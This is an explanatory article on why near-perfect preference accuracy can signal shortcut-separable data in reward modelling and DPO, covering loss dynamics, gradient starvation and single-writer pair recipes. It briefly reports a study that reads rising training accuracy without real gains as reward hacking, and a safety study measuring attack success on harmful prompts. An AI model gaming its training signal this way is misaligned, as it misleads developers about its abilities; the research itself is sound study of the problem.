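# When a perfect preference accuracy score signals a trivially separable dataset

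## Preference pairs, reward models and the accuracy score

A large language model first learns to continue text from a huge body of writing, then goes through post-training, in which developers shape how it answers people. Much of post-training uses comparisons. A developer collects two answers to the same prompt, records which one is better, and trains a model on thousands of such records. The developer also holds some comparisons back to test the model. Preference accuracy is the share of these that the model ranks the same way as the record. A score at or near 100% may mean that the model has learned what makes an answer good. It may also mean that the better answers were all longer, or all came from the same source, so that a model could rank them without learning anything about quality.

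### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA gathered about 40,000 pairs, using prompts that people had typed to real chatbots. Two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer to each prompt. Three to five annotators then compared the answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and justified their ratings in a sentence or two. The average of their ratings determined which answer was marked as chosen.

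Paying people to read answers is expensive, so many developers use another language model as the judge. Some use no judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study a recipe in which a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. Model size alone determines the label, and nobody compares the two answers.

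### Scores, margins and accuracy

A reward model gives each answer a single number. To build one, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links two scores to a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

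The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the margins, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of worth.

For the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on top of Mount Everest?", the chosen answer is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low", and the rejected one is "100 °C". If a reward model scores them 1.8 and 0.4, the margin is 1.4. The predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is then σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs, and for this pair it is 0.22. Minimising this loss increases the margin, but the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

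Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the pairs. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, derives the method from the usual goal of post-training, which is a high reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution to that problem multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

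r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the trained model's probability, π_ref the starting model's probability and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains, β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains on the same loss as before. (Curci and colleagues use a common variant that also divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer.)

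In the Everest pair, suppose β is 0.1 and training moves the log-probability of the chosen answer from −40 to −42 and that of the rejected answer from −30 to −41. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 and 0.1 × (−11) = −1.1, so the margin is 0.9 and the pair counts as correct. Yet the good answer has become less probable, and it is still less probable than the bad one. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the DPO score measures how training shifted the ratio between two answers' probabilities, and that a shift in the right direction does not by itself establish better output.

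Preference accuracy keeps only the sign of the margin. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it for both kinds of reward as

accuracy = (pairs with a positive margin + ½ × pairs with a zero margin) / all pairs

In the accuracy score, a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 10. A model that gives every answer the same score gets 50%.

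### Separable and trivially separable

A set of preference pairs is separable if some scoring rule scores the chosen answer above the rejected one in every pair. A lookup table could do this for almost any finite set, so separability is only informative when the rule also works on new pairs from the same source.

A model that learns how good answers differ from bad ones should separate them, so separability alone is not a flaw in a dataset. Razin and colleagues tested reward models on a graph puzzle. Each prompt described a network of points, and both answers listed those points in some order. The chosen list traced a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point exactly once, and the rejected list did not. On held-out puzzles, an ordinary reward model reached an accuracy of 0.980 and an implicit one 0.993. A score near 100% is what one would hope for here, because anyone can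 check the labels and the answers don't differ in length, since both are orderings of the same points.

Problems arise when answers can be separated by a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being the reason one answer is better. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases as common shortcuts in reward modelling. A dataset is trivially separable when shortcuts alone predict its labels almost perfectly. Curci and colleagues require that the accuracy formula give ½ when the reward is replaced with a single surface feature, such as whether the answer contains bullet points. A feature unrelated to quality should predict the label no better than chance.

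Their own data fell well short of that. They took answers to school mathematics problems from two pairs of models and reduced each answer to eleven formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks. They then trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using only these features, with no information about whether the answers were correct. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn chosen answer outscores a randomly drawn rejected one, was 83% on one pair of models and 100% on the other.

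"Trivially separable" is also used more loosely. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say they avoided trivially separable pairs, meaning pairs that set a strong research report against an obviously weak one. Such a pair may be easy for legitimate reasons. From here on, the term refers only to separation by shortcuts.

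### Three explanations of a perfect score

A model that scores 100% on held-out pairs may have learned the intended criterion or a shortcut, such as response length. Test material may also have leaked into training, a known problem with public benchmarks, so that the model recalls the labels. More than one of these explanations can apply, for example when the model uses quality to solve some pairs and length to solve the rest.

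Leakage is the easiest problem to guard against. Lv and colleagues split their data by query, so that no question appears on both sides of the split, and Curci and colleagues group theirs by prompt. This doesn't remove shortcuts such as answer length, because if the larger model writes longer answers to every prompt, its answers to the unseen prompts are longer too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general argument with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to judge by position instead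 of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit any test set made the same way, so a score on such a test can't show which rule the network learned.

If the chosen answer is both more accurate and longer in every preference pair from a source, then "pick the more accurate answer" and "pick the longer answer" give the same result on every training and held-out pair, because the coincidence holds in both sets after a random split. Even an imperfect coincidence is hard to catch. Two rules that disagree on a share ε of the pairs can differ in accuracy score by at most ε. If the more accurate answer is the shorter one in 0.2% of pairs, a random test set of 500 contains one such pair on average, and about 37% of the time it contains none.

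Only pairs in which a shortcut points to the rejected answer can show whether a judge relies on it. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited a dataset of human preferences between descriptions of emotion. A simple word-frequency classifier could identify which system had written a description with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing, and some systems won more often than others. On pairs in which people had preferred the description from the system that usually lost, the trained judges chose the usual winner 63–80% of the time, and their scores dropped to between 20 and 42, where random guessing gives about 50. The judges' overall scores were far from perfect, but the average still hid their use of a shortcut.

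### What 500 out of 500 proves

Suppose a model ranks all 500 held-out pairs correctly. If its true accuracy on such pairs were p, the probability of a perfect score would be p^500, which equals 5% when p is 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.994. The result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy of at least 99.4%. A perfect score on only 50 pairs would support at least 94.2%. Both figures assume independent draws. Ten pairs that share one prompt carry less information than ten pairs with different prompts, so the real bound is looser when pairs share prompts.

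The bound applies only to pairs drawn the same way as the test pairs. If the chosen answer is always longer in the source data, a model that has learned only "longer is better" scores 500 out of 500, which gives the 99.4% bound, but it scores zero on pairs where the better answer is shorter. Using a larger test set from the same source doesn't change this.

### How often people agree

A perfect score also deserves a second look because people don't come close to full agreement on most questions of taste or helpfulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and that a second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the figure was 72%. The rate depends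 on what people are judging. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% agreement on a sample of 300 general prompts, while readers in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and participants may sometimes have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between annotators were between a tie and a definite choice, and annotators agreed well when both picked a side.

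Disagreement among people limits how accurate a model can be. If η is the probability that a person prefers the first answer of a pair, the best possible accuracy is the average of max(η, 1 − η) across pairs, as Wills and colleagues show. If two people in three prefer the first answer, even a model that always predicts the majority preference matches a single person's label only 67% of the time.

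The accuracy ceiling is often confused with the rate at which annotators agree. Lv and colleagues had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Lv and colleagues treat that figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. This bound is too strict, because the final labels came from a majority vote, which is steadier than any one expert. If the experts judge independently and every pair is equally contested, 71.4% agreement implies that about 83% of experts would prefer the same report in each pair, and a model that always picked that report would match a three-person vote about 92% of the time. If instead some pairs are clear-cut and the rest are coin flips, the ceiling is about 71%. The true ceiling probably lies between these two figures, and a score of 100% would be unexpected anywhere in that range.

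Removing contested pairs can raise the ceiling that human disagreement places on accuracy. Wang and colleagues kept only the three annotations that agreed best for each pair, then dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. The remaining pairs had a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.89. A very high score is less surprising on such data than on raw judgements. If a rule assigns the labels, for example by always marking the larger model's answer as chosen, human disagreement sets no ceiling. A classifier that can recognise which model wrote each answer will then score 100%, whether or not the larger model's answer is better.

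## What training does once the pairs can be separated

Training continues after a model ranks every pair correctly, because the loss is still above zero and wider margins lower it further. What the model learns from then on depends on which feature separated the pairs and, in DPO, on how the method turns probabilities into rewards.

### Why the margins keep growing

The last layer of a reward model usually multiplies the numbers in h, the internal representation of a prompt and answer, by a list of weights u and adds up the results. The margin of a pair is therefore u·(h_chosen − h_rejected), and the loss is −ln σ of that margin. This is logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, with the difference between two representations as its input. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues,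 2024) describes reward modelling as training a binary classifier.

Logistic regression has no finite best-fitting weights on separable data, because doubling any weights that rank every pair correctly doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent trains a linear model on such data with no penalty on large weights, every margin grows without limit. After t steps, the weights have grown roughly in proportion to ln t and the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t. The direction of the weights approaches the max-margin separator, which makes the smallest margin as large as it can be for weights of a given size.

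The growth is slow because each pair contributes less as its margin widens. The derivative of −ln σ(m) is −σ(−m), so σ(−m) is the weight of a pair in each update. The last column below comes from solving dm/dt = σ(−m) for a single pair that starts at a margin of 0.

| Margin m | Predicted probability σ(m) | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) | Training time to reach m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
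| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 152 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 22,035 |

The accuracy score is the same for the last three rows. A pair that the model ranks wrongly, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88, about as much as 130 correctly ranked pairs with margins of 5 combined. Mistakes therefore dominate training while any remain. In a trivially separable dataset, the model soon ranks every pair correctly, and the loss on pairs that compare a strong generator's response with a weak one's can drop close to zero early in training.

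Real training departs from the theorem because developers stop after a few passes over the data, often penalise large weights, and mostly use optimisers such as Adam, which, as Soudry and colleagues note, changes the direction that the weights approach. Disagreement in the data would also stop the margin from growing indefinitely. If 80 people out of 100 prefer one answer and the dataset includes all 100 votes, the best margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), most preference datasets use a single rater or publish only the aggregate verdict, so a contested pair enters training as if everyone agreed.

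### How one feature starves the others

Suppose that in every training pair, the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one by 3 units in length and 1 unit in correctness, and that a reward model scores answers on these two features alone. Each update changes a feature's weight in proportion to that feature's difference, so if both weights start at zero, the weight on length is always three times the weight on correctness. Length therefore supplies nine tenths of the margin between the two scores, because its weight and its difference are both three times as large.

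On a new pair whose correct answer is 3 units shorter, the same model produces a margin of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, which gives the correct answer a 2% chance of being preferred. Further training lowers this margin to −8 by the time the training pairs reach a margin of 10. If the training answers had been equally long, the same amount of training would have raised the contribution of correctness to 2.6 instead of 0.5. Correctness contributed less here because length had already widened the margins, which left little gradient for correctness.

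Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a dataset, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. The training pictures still showed features such as whiskers and ears, but the network scored 100% on test pictures altered the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They also derived a bound for a completely reliable feature that appears in only 10% of a class's examples. When the network's confidence reaches 99.99% on examples with only the common feature, it is at most 72% on an example with only the rare one.

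A small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network trained to sort points in a plane into two classes. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the classes, but only the horizontal one after a slight shift in the data made a straight line sufficient. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam all failed to make it use the vertical coordinate again. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs succeeded, because it limits the dominant feature's contribution and so allows the other's to grow.

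Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how far networks favour the simplest feature available. They stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half of the image was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the digits among test images lowered the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. In one of their synthetic datasets, the networks relied on the simplest feature even though it could reach only 95% accuracy and several more complex features could each reach 100%.

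The simplest feature isn't always the shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly, on images of digits with an extra pixel that predicts the label. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

The amount of data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which favors a more complex rule only if the rule saves more bits in describing the labels than it takes to describe the added complexity. If a shortcut is right for 95% of 10,000 pairs, recording the labels takes about 2,860 more bits than it would with a perfect rule. Compression therefore favors the perfect rule if its description adds fewer than 2,860 bits,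 and with ten times the data that limit is ten times higher. If the shortcut is right for every pair, a better rule saves nothing, and on this account no amount of further data from the same source would move the model off the shortcut.

These experiments used images and synthetic points. A reward model starts from a language model that may already represent correctness in an accessible form, so correctness need not be the feature it learns slowly. But the loss is the same, and its gradient still vanishes once some feature has separated the pairs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that simplicity bias has no known generic solution. Changing the data can help in particular cases. For example, training on a pair of answers that differ only in length and are labelled a tie would push the weight on length back toward zero.

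Starvation does no harm where the shortcut still holds. *Gradient Starvation* describes it as a possible safeguard against overfitting when training and test data share the same dominant feature. Held-out pairs from the same source usually share that feature, so a model that relies on it scores well on them too.

### When preferences look certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that DPO's pull toward the starting model disappears when preferences are certain, however large β is. A formula that Chen and colleagues derive for a perfectly trained DPO model makes this easy to see:

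π(chosen) / π(rejected) = [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Here p is the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10. Training should then multiply the starting ratio by about 58 if p is 0.6, and by about a million if p is 0.8. If p is 1, the factor is infinite for any β, and the rejected answer should end up with a probability of zero.

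Few real preferences are that certain, but small samples of raters make them look so. When 80% of people prefer an answer, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 51% of the time, and with a single rater the estimate of p is always 0 or 1. Always marking one generator's answers as chosen produces the same apparent certainty.

The objection applies at the optimum, but actual training stops well short of it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping limits the damage. They also explain why the older approach, which trains a separate reward model, may be less affected. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. The penalty for drifting therefore still has an effect when they train the language model against those rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

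Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, gives the margin a finite target. Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, which is the DPO margin before multiplication by β. IPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so training should raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and any further increase raises the loss.

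Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with a handful of possible actions. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports less encouraging results for language models. Training on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with either IPO or DPO, made them significantly worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and at the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. IPO's finite target for the training pairs evidently doesn't prevent changes elsewhere. It doesn't remove shortcuts either, because a model can reach a log-ratio gap of 5 through response length alone.

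### How the chosen answer can become less likely

In the earlier example about boiling water on Everest, the pair counted as correct even though training had made the good answer less probable. This also happens in practice. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained two models on pairs of summaries and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries on evaluation data. The margin grew in both models, but both log-probabilities fell in Llama-3 8B and rose in Mistral 7B.

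Their explanation starts from a single DPO update. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g_r that of the rejected answer's. For a small step, the changes are approximately

Δ ln π(chosen) ≈ C (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

Δ ln π(rejected) ≈ C (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

where C is the step size times β times the gradient weight σ(−m). The first change minus the second is C‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so to this approximation the update can't shrink the margin. Each change on its own can have either sign. If ‖g_c‖² is 4, ‖g_r‖² is 9 and the inner product g_c·g_r is 5, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by C and the rejected answer's by 4C, and the margin in log-probability still grows by 3C.

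Both probabilities fall when the inner product lies between a smaller ‖g_c‖² and a larger ‖g_r‖². Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer's gradient was often larger. They also showed, in simplified settings, that the inner product grows as the two answers share more tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes). Near-identical answers are therefore especially prone to this problem. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, gives the same warning about pairs with minimal differences. The model's developers chose DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the starting model.

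Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, other answers must become more likely if both answers in a pair become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that these may be answers unlike anything in the training data. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in training. At first the chosen answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen answers lost probability too, and the two unseen answers gained it. The effect was milder when the starting model already gave the chosen and rejected answers a fair amount of probability, as it would if it had written them itself.

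Yan and colleagues attribute the late decline to an imbalance in the gradients. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows very large, while the derivative for the chosen answer's probability vanishes. This is correct, but it depends on taking derivatives with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives always have equal magnitude, βσ(−m), and opposite signs. The inner product in Yuan and colleagues' account is probably the better guide to how a real network will behave, because it reflects how changing the network's parameters affects both answers at once.

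### Ranking by likelihood

Preference accuracy for a DPO model is usually based on the implicit reward, which compares the trained model with the starting one. But the trained model uses only its own probabilities when it writes an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the Everest example, the model gives the rejected answer a higher probability even though the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly.

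Most of the preference-tuned models tested in a 2024 study ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly by likelihood. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat scored between 40% and 42%. Part of the reason is that chosen answers tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the scores to 53–54%, still little better than guessing. UltraFeedback, another of the datasets, was harder because a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order.

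The starting model explains much of the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that if the starting model gives the rejected answer a log-probability c higher than the chosen answer's, DPO corrects the ranking only once the margin reaches βc. For the Everest pair, c is 10 and β is 0.1, so the required margin is 1, and training stopped just short of that at 0.9. With a starting gap of 50, which is possible for long answers, the required margin would be 5. At that margin the pair's gradient weight is 0.007, so the pair has nearly stopped affecting training before its ranking flips.

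Their experiments fit this account. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences for helpful and harmless dialogue and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily and most margins widened. Yet when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the starting model had misranked.

Chen and colleagues don't recommend likelihood ranking as a measure of quality, and a low score can have different causes. Perfect optimisation would have brought Zephyr and Tulu to between 97% and 99% at typical values of β, so the method's objective doesn't explain their shortfall. The objective might explain a low score in other cases. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a problem in which one parameter controls the probabilities of three answers. DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive all put the answers in the wrong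 order and lowered the average reward. When every pair of answers was compared equally often, DPO and IPO raised the average reward.

The models in the 2024 survey are now old, and there seems to be no comparable survey of newer ones. Researchers still use the measure, though. *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes another DPO-style method, analyzes training mainly in terms of likelihood ranking and treats that ranking as a predictor of later performance only while the model stays within a certain distance of its starting point.

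### Implicit and explicit rewards on new wording

The implicit reward tends to carry over to new cases less well than the score of an ordinary, or explicit, reward model. To find out why, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so that they differed only in how they calculated the reward.

One proposed explanation is that a DPO model has the harder task, because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The graph puzzles described earlier count against this. The implicit reward model ranked almost all the held-out pairs correctly, but it never produced a valid route when asked to. Neither the use of representations from the middle of an answer nor the comparison with the starting model explained the gap.

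Razin and colleagues instead point to the exact words in the training answers. If training leaves the internal representations fixed, one update on a pair affects explicit and implicit rewards differently. The explicit reward of a new answer changes in proportion to h_new·(h_chosen − h_rejected). A paraphrase of the chosen answer probably has a similar representation, so its reward rises too. The implicit reward changes token by token. Where the new answer has the same token as the chosen one, the update has the expected effect. Where they have different tokens that would fit the same place, the effect can reverse, because the alternatives compete for probability. For example, making "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer makes "Certainly" less likely.

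In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token, they prove that the implicit reward never exceeds 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training. The explicit reward can do much better because its weights approach the max-margin separator, as Soudry and colleagues showed. It therefore eventually ranks correctly any new pair that this separator ranks correctly.

In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, marked as chosen, and four expressing disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both reached 100% accuracy on the training prompts and on new ones. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones dropped to about 2%, which means they scored disagreement higher almost every time.

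They also trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on two public datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
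| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on RewardMATH, explicit and implicit reward models both scored 97% on held-out pairs. On mathematics pairs from another benchmark, the explicit model was nearly perfect, while the implicit model was close to guessing. The explicit model also fell to about 50% on chat and code. When the models were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit model did better, which reliance on exact wording doesn't explain. Razin and colleagues expect that other factors contribute to this result and leave them to future research.

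## How the model that wrote an answer can reveal the label

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. The developer hopes the models differ in quality, but they will also differ in how they open an answer, how they format it and which phrases they use most. A model trained on these pairs can lower its loss by using any of these differences.

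*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset as an example of this recipe. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers, and LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. The recipe is cheap because it needs no judge, whereas the usual alternative is to collect answers from many models and have a strong model grade them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grading alone cost about $10,000 for Tülu 3, an openly documented set of post-trained models.

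### From a writing habit to a label

Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share p_c of the chosen answers and a share p_r of the rejected ones. Curci and colleagues show that the feature alone predicts the label with an accuracy of

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

The rule behind this figure picks the answer that has the feature, and guesses if both answers have it or neither does. Let b be the share of pairs in which both have it. The rule is right in the share p_c − b of pairs where only the chosen answer has the feature, wrong in the share p_r − b where only the rejected answer has it, and right half the time in the rest. Its accuracy is therefore ½ + ½[(p_c − b) − (p_r − b)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r). If the feature is more common in rejected answers, the opposite rule works, which is why the figure uses the absolute value. Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write their answers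 independently, but the result holds without that assumption because b cancels.

If ties count as half, a feature that appears in 90% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones predicts the label 90% of the time. Counting how many of three such features each answer has is more accurate. If the features are independent, the chosen answer has more of them in 98.4% of pairs and the two answers tie in 1.5%, which gives an accuracy of 99.1%. With two features, it is 97.2%. Weaker features can also be combined. With 25 independent features, each appearing in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, accuracy is 60% for any one of them and about 92% for the total. The features of a model's writing tend to appear together, so combining them helps less than these figures suggest. If the three features in the first example always appeared together, counting them would still give 90%.

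A check on the whole dataset can miss such habits. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, the smaller model does the reverse, and the dataset is half mathematics and half code. Headings then appear in 50% of each model's answers and seem unrelated to the label. But the model being trained also receives the prompt as input, and within each subject headings predict the label 80% of the time.

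A model's habits predict the label less accurately when the dataset draws on more models and each model's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. Suppose every pair has one answer from a model that uses a feature 90% of the time and one from a model that uses it 10% of the time. If the first model's answer is always chosen, the feature predicts the label with 90% accuracy. If it is chosen in only 60% of pairs, the accuracy drops to 58%. Adding models doesn't remove a habit that the stronger ones share, so if stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

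### One pair of models against a judged pool

To test the recipe, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B, a small open model. Many models had written the original answers, and a language model had judged them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced all the answers with ones from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They did this with five pairs from three model families.

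Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average, with changes ranging from −0.88 to +0.67 across the five pairs. Six other models, trained on data from one of these pairs, also did worse than with the original data, and three of them fell below their starting scores.

Preference accuracy, by contrast, was about 27 points higher across models and settings during training on single-pair data, and the margins were wider. Curci and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward hacking, in which the training score rises without a matching improvement in the model's abilities. They argue that the two kinds of data should produce similar accuracy if the model were learning only about quality. That claim is too strong, because inconsistent labels from a judge limit the accuracy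 a model can reach, while labels assigned by model size don't impose that limit. Some of the 27-point gap would probably remain even if the answers had no stylistic giveaways.

Better evidence comes from their style-only classifiers, described earlier, which reached AUROCs of 83% and 100% on school mathematics problems. Curci and colleagues tested an OLMo 2 pair whose answers hardly differed in length and a second pair chosen as an extreme case. They argue that the markers separating the answers aren't part of the required format, since a marker the task really required would appear in both. The classifier wasn't run on other subjects, where formatting may be less regular.

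They also did not remove the stylistic differences and train again, so they tested only indirectly whether style caused the poor results. Their reason is that the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance. Instead, they used more models to write the answers, still without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, drew the two answers in each pair from different tiers, and marked the higher tier's answer as chosen. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

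| Trained model | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine writers, no judge | Original pool with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Adding more writers improved the results for three of the four models, but they stayed well below those from the judged pool. This may be partly because top-tier models never wrote a rejected answer and bottom-tier models never wrote a chosen one. Any single writing habit became a less reliable clue to the label, but a classifier that could recognise all nine models would still label every pair correctly. The judged pool differs from this data in both its writers and its labels, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from each difference.

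Higher learning rates badly damaged the models trained on single-pair data, so Curci and colleagues searched lower rates for that data, and their best results often came from a rate of 10⁻⁷. A model trained at such a low rate may not change much, which could help explain why so many of the single-pair results are close to zero.

### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

The recipe did more obvious harm in safety training. Wang and colleagues trained six models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on preference data meant to make them refuse harmful requests. The training sets used the same 10,000 prompts and differed only in the source of the answers and labels. They then tested each model on 100 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o grade the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting an attack as successful if the reply scored 5. They also report a keyword test, which counts an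 attack as successful unless the reply contains a stock refusal phrase. The table averages results over the six models.

| Source of the training pairs | Attacks that succeeded (GPT-4o grades) | Attacks that succeeded (keyword test) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Original dataset, labelled by people | 26% | 74% |
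| Answers from 6 similar-sized models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Answer people had chosen in the original dataset over the model's own | 57% | 86% |

The three worst datasets by either measure are those that always reject the trained model's own answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns safety best from its own answers, but only GPT-4o's grades support this. Self-generated data beat the 11-model pool for all six models by those grades, but the pool did at least as well for all six by the keyword test.

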